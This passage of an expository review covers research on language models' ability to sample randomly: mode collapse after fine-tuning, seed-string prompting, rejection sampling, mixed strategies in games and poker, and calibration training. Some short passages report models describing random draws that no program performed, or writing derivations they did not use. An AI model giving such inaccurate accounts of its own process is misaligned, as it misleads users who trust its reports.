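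If the rewards tie, the exponential equals 1 and the earlier ratio stays the same, whether the coin was fair or biased. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) discuss both cases in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that we should expect training to reduce variety when it works as intended, because the best solution under common settings is concentrated on a few outputs.

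Human graders may cause the small differences in reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which graders tended to favor answers that were already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. If that also holds for random numbers, a 7 would receive slightly more reward than a 4, and training would magnify the difference. The paper also reports that some combinations of model and data produce answers more varied than the target, so concentration is not guaranteed.

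### Tuning without reinforcement learning

Rewards can't be the whole explanation. According to Jang and colleagues, public descriptions of Mistral-7B-v0.3's tuning mention supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yet the model's mean distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45, a larger increase than Llama's. In OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 40% of the increase, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, for only 15%. The remaining 45% came from direct preference optimization, whose inventors derived its formula from the penalized reward above.

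Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, which should make a model match the frequencies in its examples, so the bias may come from the examples. If a dataset contains a certain request only once, with 7 as the answer, the loss for that request is lowest when the model always answers 7. Repeated passes over the same data could teach the model to do this even though the writer picked 7 arbitrarily. If another chatbot wrote the examples, its most common answers would be overrepresented in them. None of these studies tested either explanation.

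Log loss doesn't have to produce such certainty, though. Arabi and colleagues trained a small model with this loss on the full target distribution for each prompt, and its draws moved much closer to the targets. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports similar improvements in 12 models.

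## Can a model reach a requested frequency by writing out its own randomness?

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) used a prompt, without retraining, to have models write a string of random-looking characters, the seed string, and then compute their choice from it. They instructed the model to avoid obvious patterns in the string and to use all of it for every random decision, but left it to the model to work out how to turn the string into an answer.

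### From a string to a choice

In the simplest method, the model replaces each character with its number in ASCII, a standard code for letters, digits and symbols. It adds these numbers, divides the sum by 10 and uses the remainder to select an option. For a 70/30 choice, remainders 0 to 6 can stand for A and 7 to 9 for B.

Suppose the model writes `q7#Lm2`. The codes are 113, 55, 35, 76, 109 and 50, which add up to 438. The remainder is 8, so the answer is B. If the last character had been a 4 instead of a 2, the sum would have been 440, the remainder 0 and the answer A.

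The randomness comes from the sampler drawing the characters of the string. Arithmetic on the string then determines the answer, so the network can give the final token a probability near 1 in every run, and the answers still vary because the strings do. The network no longer has to set a precise gap between the logits of A and B, which GPT-4o had failed to do.

Misaki and Akiba used another model to sort 1,200 of DeepSeek-R1's responses by method. When the options were equally likely, R1 mostly added the character codes and took a remainder. For unequal probabilities, it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies the running total by a fixed number before adding each character, so the result also depends on the characters' order.

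In one transcript, R1 had to choose heads with 30% probability and tails with 70%. It wrote `8sD$kF3!pL9@zG2#rH4%tJ6&uK0*oM1` and applied this rule to each character in turn, starting from n = 0:

n ← (256 · n + character code) mod 100

Here "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100. The first character, 8, has the code 56, so n becomes 56. The second, s, has the code 115, and 256 · 56 + 115 = 14,451, so n becomes 51. R1 did the arithmetic correctly for all 31 characters and ended with n = 29. It had assigned the numbers below 30 to heads, so it answered heads.

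The rule has a mild flaw. Both 256 and 100 are divisible by 4, so the remainder of n after division by 4 depends only on the last character. If every string ended in 1, n could take only 25 of the 100 values. This would hardly matter here, because 8 of those 25 values give heads, or 32% instead of 30%.

The prompt also doesn't make the model choose a rule before writing the string, so in principle a model could pick whichever rule leads to the answer it already favors. This would be easy with a rule based on a single character, but it is difficult with a long string, because the model can't easily predict the remainder before doing the sum.

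### Why weakly random characters can be enough

The characters don't have to be evenly distributed. Suppose that an even sum means heads, and that each character independently has an even code with a probability of 0.7. For n characters, the probability of an even sum is

P(even) = ½ + ½ · 0.4ⁿ

Suppose each character's code independently has a 70% chance of being even. The sum of two codes is then even 58% of the time, because both codes can be even (49%) or both odd (9%). With five characters the chance of an even sum falls to 50.5%, and with ten it falls to 50.005%.

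Misaki and Akiba prove a more general bound for adding the codes and taking the remainder. If there are M equally likely options and M is a prime number, then with high probability

TV ≤ ½ · √(M − 1) · (2d₁ · 2d₂ · … · 2dₙ) + sampling error

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the i-th character's remainder and an even spread over the M options. The sampling error comes from counting a limited number of calls. In the coin example, M is 2 and each dᵢ is 0.2, so the first term for ten characters is ½ · 0.4¹⁰, the same 0.00005 as before. A longer formula covers values of M that aren't prime. For unequal targets, the only extra step is to divide many equally likely remainders among the options, as in the 70/30 example.

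The bound shrinks with length only if most characters have a dᵢ below ½. If the string is always the same, each dᵢ is 1 − 1/M, so every factor 2dᵢ is at least 1 and a longer string doesn't lower the bound. For a coin, the bound stays at 0.5 however long the string is, and 0.5 is also the actual distance, since the same string always leads to the same side. Greedy decoding would produce the same string in independent calls, apart from rounding differences.

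The bound also assumes that the characters are independent. If a model writes ten a's half the time and ten b's the other half, each character is perfectly random by the bound's measure. But the sum of ten equal character codes is always even, so the coin always lands on heads.

To allow for dependence, Misaki and Akiba prove a second bound. It requires every character in an alphabet of size A to keep a probability of at least δ, whatever the model has already written. It also requires a hash function picked at random from a suitable family. With a probability of roughly 1 − ε,

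TV ≤ √M / (2ε) · [(1 − (A − 1)δ)² + (A − 1)δ²]^(n/2) + sampling error

If δ is 0, as it is for a fixed string, the bracket can equal 1 and length again makes no difference.

At realistic lengths this guarantee is weak. In a sample of 5,000, R1's strings averaged about 45 characters and used an alphabet of 167 characters, and the least likely characters to follow a given character had probabilities of around 0.0006. For a hash with 100 possible values and an ε of 0.1, the first term is about 0.46, much more than the errors the researchers measured with such strings. Neighboring characters in R1's strings were also close to independent in whether their codes were odd or even. So the mathematics explains why the method can work, but whether it does depends on the model.

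Misaki and Akiba also tried to remove the sampler's contribution by setting the temperature to 0 and having a 32-billion-parameter model write 100 strings, each with the earlier ones in the prompt. Because longer reasoning produced strings that were harder to compress, they conclude that reasoning alone can create high-entropy strings. But a string can be hard to compress without being random. The digits of π are hard to compress with ordinary software, yet they are the same every time, and a model that started afresh at temperature 0 would probably write the same first string again.

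### Results for five models

To measure the frequencies, Misaki and Akiba ran each task in ten batches of 100 independent calls. The baseline prompt also told the model to reason before answering, but didn't ask for a string. This table shows the average total variation distance for a coin with 30% heads, and for nine options of which one has a probability of 36% and the others 8% each:

| Model | Coin, no string | Coin, with string | Nine options, no string | Nine options, with string |
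|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |

An ordinary random number generator scored 0.040 on the coin and 0.128 on the nine options, so the last two models were about as accurate as a test with 100 calls can measure. Both are reasoning models that write at length before they answer.

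The main results use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average R:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the 30/70 coin, GPT-4o's divergence fell from 117.28 to 9.59 thousandths. A model that always answers tails has a P of (0, 1), and the target Q is (0.3, 0.7), so R is (0.15, 0.85). The two KL terms are 0.1625 and 0.0720, and half their sum is 0.1173. This matches GPT-4o's baseline, which also didn't vary at all between batches. Without a string, then, GPT-4o answered tails in all 1,000 calls.

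QwQ-32B was slightly worse at flipping a fair coin when it wrote a string first, though the difference was well within the noise. Misaki and Akiba found that 947 of 1,000 strings began with 7. This does no harm if the model uses the whole string, but in 50 responses QwQ used only the first character. Of those, 45 strings began with 7, which has an odd character code, and 43 of the 45 led to tails. Over 1,000 calls, these responses would raise the share of tails by only about two percentage points.

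Longer strings help up to a point. On the nine-option task, strings of 8 characters gave R1 a distance of 0.446, barely better than no string. The distance fell to 0.222 with 16 characters and 0.141 with 24, then rose to 0.264 when the prompt asked for 128. The researchers attribute the rise to arithmetic errors in long calculations. The poor result for 8 characters is more surprising, because eight fairly random, independent characters should be enough. R1's short strings may have been much more predictable than they looked, or R1 may have used them badly. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the prompt that requires exactly 16 characters, so it may understate how well the method can work.

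Small models often can't carry out the calculation. When Qwen3-1.7B flipped a fair coin, writing out the string raised its divergence from 0.021 to 0.107, equivalent to one side coming up roughly 90% of the time instead of 70%. An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from R1's output did much better, improving on all five tasks.

The gains were also modest for continuous distributions. When R1 had to draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest gap between its cumulative frequencies and the target fell from 0.220 to 0.187. For a perfect generator drawing 100 numbers, this gap averages about 0.09.

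Using R1 and up to 64 options, Misaki and Akiba compared the string with higher temperatures, example draws, a list of earlier picks, and 50 paraphrases of the request with the options in random order. The paraphrases came closest to matching the string. They worked well when all options were meant to be equally likely, but were less accurate when one was meant to be more likely, because shuffling can remove a preference for a position but can't make the model pick the right option more often.

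This method uses many tokens for a single coin flip. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* used it as a baseline and allowed up to 2,048 tokens for the string, the reasoning and the answer.

### Why a written random number fails

Other step-by-step prompts have done much worse. Jang and colleagues tested eight prompts for single draws, one of which told GPT-4o to follow a standard sampling algorithm. The model had to write out the cumulative probabilities, draw a number u between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contains u. For a 70/30 target, it would answer A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise. The algorithm is exact if u is evenly spread, but GPT-4o's mean distance from the target, over five targets, was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a plain request. A prompt to simulate a draw silently in four steps gave 0.43.

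On the 70/30 task, the model's written values of u averaged 0.46 and all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the algorithm returned A every time. The distance from the requested distribution was 0.30, compared with 0.11 when the same model used a seed string on the 30/70 coin.

One explanation is that a single number contains too little randomness, while a long string contains plenty. We can test this by measuring entropy in bits. A 70/30 choice needs only 0.88 bits. GPT-4o's values of u had a standard deviation of 0.059, and if they had two decimals and followed a bell curve, they contained about 4.6 bits, five times as many as needed. The true figure could be much lower if GPT-4o repeated a few values often, which it may have done. Jang and colleagues don't report how often each value came up.

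But even 4.6 bits would not have helped here, because the algorithm only checks whether u is above or below 0.7, and every value between 0.23 and 0.65 is below it. A rule based on the last digit of u might have done better with the same numbers. Taking the remainder of a sum works similarly, since a small change to any character can change the result. A string therefore contains more randomness than a single number, and the usual rules for turning it into a choice don't require that randomness to be evenly spread.

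The amount of randomness also seems to matter, because R1 did much worse with 8 characters than with 24. When Misaki and Akiba instead put a fresh string from a real random number generator into each prompt, R1's choices also came closer to the target. Arithmetic was evidently not the main obstacle for R1. Its own strings still worked better for unequal probabilities, perhaps because it wrote strings it could handle easily.

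The two GPT-4o experiments are not directly comparable, however. Jang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, which left little room for calculation. On two of their five tasks, GPT-4o also mostly did not use the number it had written, u. Its answer matched u in only 37.5% of cases on one task and 20% on the other. Misaki and Akiba warn that a reasoning model may similarly make up a derivation without using its string, so they recommend that the prompt explicitly ask for a written calculation. A cleaner test would keep GPT-4o and the token limit the same and change only the rule, for example by using the last digit of u instead of its size.

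### Accepting and rejecting coin flips

A model can also correct randomness that comes from elsewhere. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted rejection sampling, a standard statistical method that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. Their version, verbalized rejection sampling, works as follows:

1. An ordinary program flips a fair coin and gets 1 or 0.
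2. The model receives this result, together with descriptions of the target distribution and the fair coin. It replies T to accept the result or F to reject it.
3. If the model accepts, the program keeps the result. Otherwise it flips again and sends a new prompt.

The model should accept a result x with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x))

where P is the target distribution, Q is the fair coin, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If the target is 70% ones, P/Q is 1.4 for a one and 0.6 for a zero, so M is 1.4. The model should then accept every one and 3/7 of the zeros. Out of 100 flips, it would keep 50 ones and about 21 zeros, and 50 out of 71 is 70%. On average this takes 1.4 calls for each result kept, and at most 2 for any target.

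Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets, from 0% to 100% ones, and collected 100 results for each. They described the targets in four different ways. Their score adds up the distances for all the targets, and dividing it by 101 gives the mean total variation distance:

| Model | Direct request | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.196 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.208 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 | 0.066 |
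| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.201 | 0.054 |

A perfect generator would score about 0.03. The improvement is large, but part of it comes from the outside coin. For a fair-coin target, the model only has to accept everything, because the program's flips already match the target.

A model whose decisions to accept or reject never varied could produce ones only 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. If it always picked the rate nearest to the target, its mean distance would be about 0.12. A model that answers a direct request with the likelier option scores 0.25, so the outside coin alone could halve the error. All four models scored below 0.12, though GPT-4.1 nano only just, so their decisions must have varied from call to call.

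Some of the decisions were not random. In one log, Llama had to decide whether to accept a zero when the target was 75% ones. It correctly calculated an acceptance probability of one third, but wrote that it couldn't generate the random number it needed. Instead, it applied a rule of accepting only if the probability was at least one half, and rejected the zero. If Llama always did this, every result would be a one. In a log for a direct request with the same target, it wrote that it would make "a fair and transparent decision", then chose a number in the range that stood for 1.

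Xiao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why rejection sampling should still help. Assume that the model always accepts when it should, and that its acceptance probability is otherwise off by at most c. If q is the share of flips that call for a random decision, which is one half here, then

TV ≤ q·M·c / (1 − q·M·c)

For a target of 70% ones, q·M is 0.7, so an error of 0.2 in the acceptance probability puts the final frequencies off by at most 0.16. The advantage over a direct draw disappears when the target is very uneven. With 95% ones, q·M is 0.95, and the same error can put the frequencies off by up to 0.23, more than it would in a direct draw.

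The wording of the prompt explains part of the gain for some models. To remove the outside randomness, the researchers always proposed a one and adjusted the target so that the correct acceptance rate equaled the frequency they wanted. Llama's mean distance was then 0.117, between its two scores in the table, but GPT-4.1 nano's rose to 0.264, worse than with a direct request. Llama had often left M out of its calculation. When the prompt explained how to compute M, Llama's distance under full rejection sampling rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.073, so correct reasoning about the probability does not explain why the method worked.

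Longer reasoning didn't reliably help with direct requests either. When Xiao and colleagues asked for explanations of up to 500 words, the error sometimes grew with length for GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. Reasoning seems to help when it includes a usable source of randomness, such as a seed string, and a rule for turning that randomness into a choice.

### Calling a random number generator

A model has little need to write out its own randomness if the software around it can run code. One line of Python can compare a pseudo-random number with 0.7 and return A or B at the requested frequencies. The model only has to write the line and copy the result. Alternatively, the model can state the probabilities once and leave every draw to a separate program, as in the test where Jang and colleagues scored GPT-4o's written probabilities. Xiao and colleagues agree that such tools are efficient and unbiased,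 but argue that their own method is useful in systems that don't allow code and for what it reveals about the models.

Code can still go wrong if the program sets a fixed seed, as programming examples often do to make results repeatable, because each new run then returns the same "random" number. The model must also call the tool correctly. Misaki and Akiba gave R1 two tools, one for random integers and one for random strings, and tested it on open-ended requests such as naming a horse or writing a story. They counted the distinct answers among eight. R1 averaged 4.70 with a plain prompt, 5.72 with the tools, 6.00 with an outside random string in the prompt and 6.19 when it wrote its own seed string. They attribute the tools' weaker result to R1's frequent mistakes in function names and arguments. Models with more tool training would probably make fewer such mistakes. The test also measured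 variety, so it doesn't show that a seed string matches requested frequencies better than code does.

We know less about when models use a generator without being told to. Misaki and Akiba's prompt instructed R1 to call a tool whenever it needed randomness, and the other experiments in this section gave the models no tools. Models seem to associate random choices with generators. The smaller version of R1 that Coronado-Blázquez tested suggested Python code that it couldn't run. In a transcript from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a reasoning model had to pick a digit from 0 to 9. According to the summary of its thinking, it would "essentially call my internal pseudo-random number generator", and it answered 7. Because a model may describe a draw that no program carried out, a user who needs a real random number should check the record of tool calls.

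## Can models play mixed strategies in games?

In most of the tests so far, the prompt stated the frequencies. In some games, players must work out the frequencies themselves, and they lose money or points if they are predictable. If a goalkeeper always dives to the right, penalty takers will shoot to the left. In game theory, playing a mixed strategy means choosing among moves at random with set probabilities, and playing a pure strategy means always choosing the same move.

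To play a mixed strategy, a model has to recognize that the game calls for randomness, calculate the probabilities, and then choose its moves at those rates. Experiments have found failures at each step.

### A game with unequal stakes

Yang and Zhang used a version of the game matching pennies that is small enough to solve by hand. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One of them, the matcher, wins if the choices are the same, and the other wins if they differ. This table shows what the matcher wins or loses:

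| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | +$1.50 | −$1.50 |
| Matcher plays tails | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |

The opponent wins whatever the matcher loses. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, its average winnings are

against heads: 1.5p − 1.0(1 − p) = 2.5p − 1

against tails: −1.5p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 2.5p

The opponent profits by playing tails if p is above 0.4 and by playing heads if p is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4, both expressions are zero, so the opponent can't profit either way. The matcher should therefore play heads 40% of the time, even though heads offers the larger win, because it also risks the larger loss. A similar calculation for the opponent gives 50% heads. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The value of the game is 0, since both players break even on average.

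An opponent who knows p, the matcher's probability of playing heads, can win 2.5 · |p − 0.4| per round on average. This is $1.50 against a matcher who always plays heads and $1.00 against one who always plays tails. A matcher who flips a fair coin loses an average of 25 cents a round to an opponent who always plays tails. With only two options, |p − 0.4| is also the total variation distance from the equilibrium, so every 0.1 of distance costs the matcher 25 cents a round.

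The matcher loses this money only if the opponent can predict its choices. Against an opponent who flips a fair coin, heads and tails both earn the matcher nothing on average, so a single answer of "tails" is never a mistake. But anyone with access to the same language model can easily discover its biases by running a prompt many times and counting the answers.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on this game in *The Illusion of Randomness*. They made 100 independent calls to each model, each time telling it to reason about the Nash equilibrium and then choose one exact action.

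All 20 models correctly stated the rule of playing each move one-third of the time, but few came close to following it. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest total variation distance from an even split, at 0.107, while a perfect random generator would average about 0.06 over 100 games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored above 0.63, and Qwen2.5-Max scored 0.667, which means it played the same move every time.

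Guo and colleagues cite earlier reports of this gap, including a 2024 study of mixed-strategy games by Alonso Silva and an experiment in which GPT-4 stated the rule but played rock in 67 of 100 games. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had GPT-4o-mini play rock-paper-scissors and concluded that its outputs were "not very stochastic".

The models' choices depended heavily on the order in which the prompt listed the moves. Over 1,000 games with each order, GPT-4o played rock 43% of the time when the prompt listed rock, paper, scissors, but 92% of the time when it listed scissors, rock, paper. An opponent who always played paper would win 26 more games per hundred than they lost with the first order, and 91 more with the second. GPT-4.5 tended to play whatever beats the first move on the list. Based on its responses, Guo and colleagues suspect that it treated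 that move as the opponent's likely choice.

Eleven of the 20 models favored rock in all six possible orders of the moves. Word frequency can't explain this, because "paper" is more common than "rock" in the large text collections the researchers checked. The choices were still uneven when the researchers replaced the names of the moves with random ten-letter strings, which removed any association of rocks with strength. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to pick the first string, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 preferred the middle one.

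Larger models did no better. The average distance over the six orders was 0.167 for Llama 3 8B and 0.472 for Llama 3 405B. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers asked for a one-word answer, DeepSeek-V3 chose paper every time at all six temperatures they tried.

### Finding the odds from the payoffs

Nearly every text about rock-paper-scissors gives the one-third rule, so a model can state it from memory. In the matching-pennies game above, the model has to calculate the probabilities from the payoffs, which Yang and Zhang varied to change the correct answer. They found that models could work out the right strategy but didn't play it.

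Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nearly always played the side with the higher probability, just as they had when the prompt stated the percentages. With the payoffs in the table, that side is tails, and a player who always chooses it loses $1.00 a round to an opponent who notices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 varied their answers more, but not at the correct rates. Yang and Zhang suspect the game setting influenced these three, because all five models had shown the same step in the RNA task, where the correct split could be calculated from two counts.

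They then presented a similar game as a business decision. A startup and a large competitor must each choose between a luxury and an affordable product at the same time. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both choose the same. The competitor wants to drive the startup out of business. If we take this to mean that it wants the startup to earn as little as possible, the startup should choose luxury with a probability p that makes its average earnings the same against either choice:

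15(1 − p) = 10p

This gives a p of 0.6 and average earnings of $6 million, whatever the competitor does.

The models were much less likely to look for this solution than in the coin version. In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the $15 million would tempt the startup, that the competitor would therefore block it by choosing affordable, and that the startup should choose luxury. But a competitor that takes this reasoning one step further will also choose luxury, and the startup will earn nothing. Each player can keep adding steps, and a mixed strategy avoids this problem because there is no fixed choice to predict. Gemini never considered randomizing, so its mistake came before any calculation or draw.

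### Will a model use a random number generator?

A random number generator can make the final draw, but the model still has to decide to use it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this with six recent models. It also cites a 2025 study by Lingyu Yang in which the system supplied the random choices, so the models only had to decide whether to randomize.

Foster's game is another version of matching pennies. The matcher chooses Top or Bottom and the opponent chooses Left or Right, where Top matches Left and Bottom matches Right. The opponent earns $20 if the choices differ and $10 if they match. The matcher earns $10 if the choices differ, $20 if they match on Bottom and Right, and k times $10 if they match on Top and Left. Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8.

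The equilibrium is surprising. The matcher's probabilities have to leave the opponent with nothing to gain from either choice, and the opponent's prizes don't depend on k. The matcher should therefore play Top half the time, even when matching there pays $80. The opponent should play Left with the probability q that makes Top and Bottom equally good for the matcher:

kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q)

This simplifies to q = 1/k, so a larger prize for the matcher should make the opponent choose Left less often without changing how the matcher plays. But in an earlier experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of human matchers chose Top in the version with the largest prize.

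The models behaved almost the same way. With reasoning turned on but no generator, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of calls when k was 8. Foster read a sample of the replies, and all 12 from Qwen3.8 27B and all 16 from Gemma 4 31B contained a correct calculation of the equilibrium followed by an argument for a single move. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

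Gemini 3.8 Flash made inconsistent assumptions in the two roles. As the matcher, it mostly assumed that the opponent would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As the opponent, it expected the matcher to go for the large prize, and it never played Left when k was 4 or 8. If two copies of Gemini played each other at k = 8, the matcher would almost always choose Top and the opponent would choose Right, so the opponent would win nearly every time. Gemini may also have memorized the human experiment, since it named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as the matcher when k was 4.

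In some cases the average frequencies were right even though the models weren't randomizing. When k is 2, both players should choose each option half the time, and the models' overall shares as matcher were close to 50%. But Gemma picked the first option listed in all 1,440 calls. Its average was even only because Foster put each option first in half of the prompts.

Claude Haiku 5.5 came close to the equilibrium frequency for another reason. As the opponent, it played Left in 16.7% of calls when k was 8, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. In the sampled replies, it chose Right because Right had the higher equilibrium probability, or Left because that would raise the two players' combined earnings. Its choices seem to have varied because it wrote different arguments in different calls, not because it tried to randomize.

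Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, "if you find it useful". The first three columns of this table show how often each model used the tool and how often it chose Top, as the matcher with k = 8. The last two show how much more an opponent could earn against the model than at equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. Foster estimated this gain by finding the opponent's best move against half of the model's replies and testing it on the other half. All figures are percentages.

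| Model | Used the tool | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80 | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92 | 96.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
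| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 24.1 | 11.1 |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. The other four models remained exploitable. Gemma rarely used the tool when k was 4 or 8. It could use it, though. In a separate task where the prompt stated the probabilities, it used the tool in all 4,320 calls, with an average error under one percentage point. Its problem in the game was therefore mostly failing to identify that a random choice was needed. Nemotron used the tool in most games but drew at the wrong rate. As the opponent, it played Left 30.6% of the time when it should have done so 12.5% of the time.

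Because Foster's prompt described a one-time game against a stranger, Gemma's choice of a single move could be defended if the opponent couldn't predict it. But without the tool, two runs of the matcher's prompt agreed in 90% to 99% of cases when k was 8, depending on the model. An opponent could predict the move by running the same prompt once on another copy of the model.

### Playing the same opponent repeatedly

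In a repeated game, the opponent can also learn from the order of the moves. Foster had the six models make ten decisions in a row with stated probabilities while showing them their earlier choices. When the target was 50%, five of the models came within five percentage points of it, but they did so by switching sides in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. If they did the same in ordinary matching pennies for $1 a round, an opponent who always expected a switch would be right at least 80% of the time and win an average of at least 60 cents a round.

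*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports repeated play of 48 games with randomly generated payoffs. Twelve of the games have only a mixed equilibrium, and no model came near it in any of these, with either greedy decoding or a temperature of 0.7. Under greedy decoding, two copies of Llama-8B repeated the same pair of moves from the second round on in five of the 12 games, and one copy lost every remaining round. Greedy decoding explains the lack of randomness, but the losing copy also failed to respond to the history of the game.

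A model can become much harder to exploit if it writes a seed string and then calculates its choice from that string. Misaki and Akiba had a language model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find and exploit patterns. Each match lasted 100 games, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The programs could see all the earlier moves, but the model couldn't.

With a seed string, the model's average score was close to zero, as expected of a perfectly random player. It scored lower when the prompt told it to choose randomly without a string, and it lost consistently when the prompt let it choose in any way. The model didn't see earlier moves, so it couldn't fall into a habit of alternating, and the programs could mainly exploit a preference for one move. The match was therefore largely another test of how evenly the model chose among the moves. A perfectly random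 player averages zero against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. To win on average, a player has to exploit the opponent's habits, which means giving up some of the protection that random play provides against being exploited.

### Poker

Poker players need mixed strategies because a bet can reveal something about their hidden cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents will learn to fold, so the player also has to bluff with some weak ones. Suppose the pot is $100, the player bets another $100, and a bluff always loses if the opponent calls. The opponent then risks $100 to win $200. If b is the share of bets that are bluffs, the opponent's average gain from calling is

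200b − 100(1 − b)

This is zero when b is one third. With fewer bluffs the opponent should always fold, and with more the opponent should always call.

In a full game, the right frequencies depend on the cards, the earlier bets and all the hands each player might hold, and programs called solvers approximate them. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, argue that models can't easily learn these frequencies from human writing, because forum posts and coaching examples tend to explain single memorable decisions. They converted a solver's output into short written rules, gave these to models in eight configurations, and had the models write down a probability for each possible action. With the rules, the average distance between the models' probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the models' most likely action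 matched the solver's in 76.1% of cases, up from 57.2%. The models got better at calculating a mixed strategy, but these scores don't measure whether they would bet or fold at the rates they wrote down.

Models were less successful in actual play against a strong opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a poker program that approximates equilibrium play. All played far below its level, despite great progress in recent years. According to Wang and colleagues, the best model in the benchmark, a version of GPT-5.3, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while a player who folded every hand would lose 75. A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt.

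Poor mixing is only one possible reason for these losses, because models also misread cards and misjudge the strength of their hands. Good results don't necessarily show that a model mixes well, either. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play expert-level poker without extra training or a solver, but a player can win a lot of money with predictable habits if opponents don't notice them.

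## Can training teach models to sample at requested frequencies?

Turning a base model into a chatbot tends to make its random choices more lopsided, but further training can partly reverse this. Researchers usually use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little longer on examples of one kind of task.

### Training on every valid answer

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, gave an early demonstration with three chat models. When the prompt asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B both answered 5 more than 60% of the time. The researchers listed all the valid answers to a prompt and trained the model to minimize

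L = −Σ p\*(y) · log p(y), summed over all valid answers y

where p\*(y) is the target probability of answer y and p(y) is the model's. This is the log loss of ordinary training, applied to the whole list at once, and it is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Each answer has to include a token that marks its end. Otherwise "1" would also count as the beginning of "10", and 10 could never be as likely as 1.

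Training a small set of added weights, less than 0.1% of the total, made the models' number choices almost uniform. Before training, the answers from Gemma and Llama 2 were about as varied, measured by entropy, as a uniform choice among three numbers, and those from Mistral 7B were about as varied as a uniform choice among six or seven. Afterwards, all three models came close to a uniform choice among ten. The researchers also trained each model on 200 first names drawn from US birth records. Before this training, the models gave 129 to 225 different names in 1,000 answers. Afterwards they gave 442 to 490, and most of the answers were names outside the training list. A real sample of 1,000 babies had 714 different names.

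The skill carried over to similar requests. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 also chose numbers almost evenly from 1 to 45 when given newly worded prompts. To test less similar requests, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, such as naming a random fruit, an African country or a date in June. The answers became more varied on every task, but for fruits and countries the improvement was clearly smaller than when the training had included the task.

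These tests mostly reward variety. A model could do well by learning to spread out its answers whenever the prompt contains the word "random", but that habit wouldn't help it choose between two options with 70/30 odds.

### A target for each token

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* also used uneven targets. The researchers wrote 1,988 training prompts, each a request for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, such as a bell curve with a certain mean and width. The prompts covered 24 families of distributions, and the researchers compared two ways of training on these prompts.

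With soft targets, the model learns the exact probability that each possible next token should have. To compute these probabilities, the researchers arrange the valid answers in a tree that branches at every token. If the text so far is s, the target for the next token v is

q(v | s) = (total probability of the answers that begin with s and v) / (total probability of the answers that begin with s)

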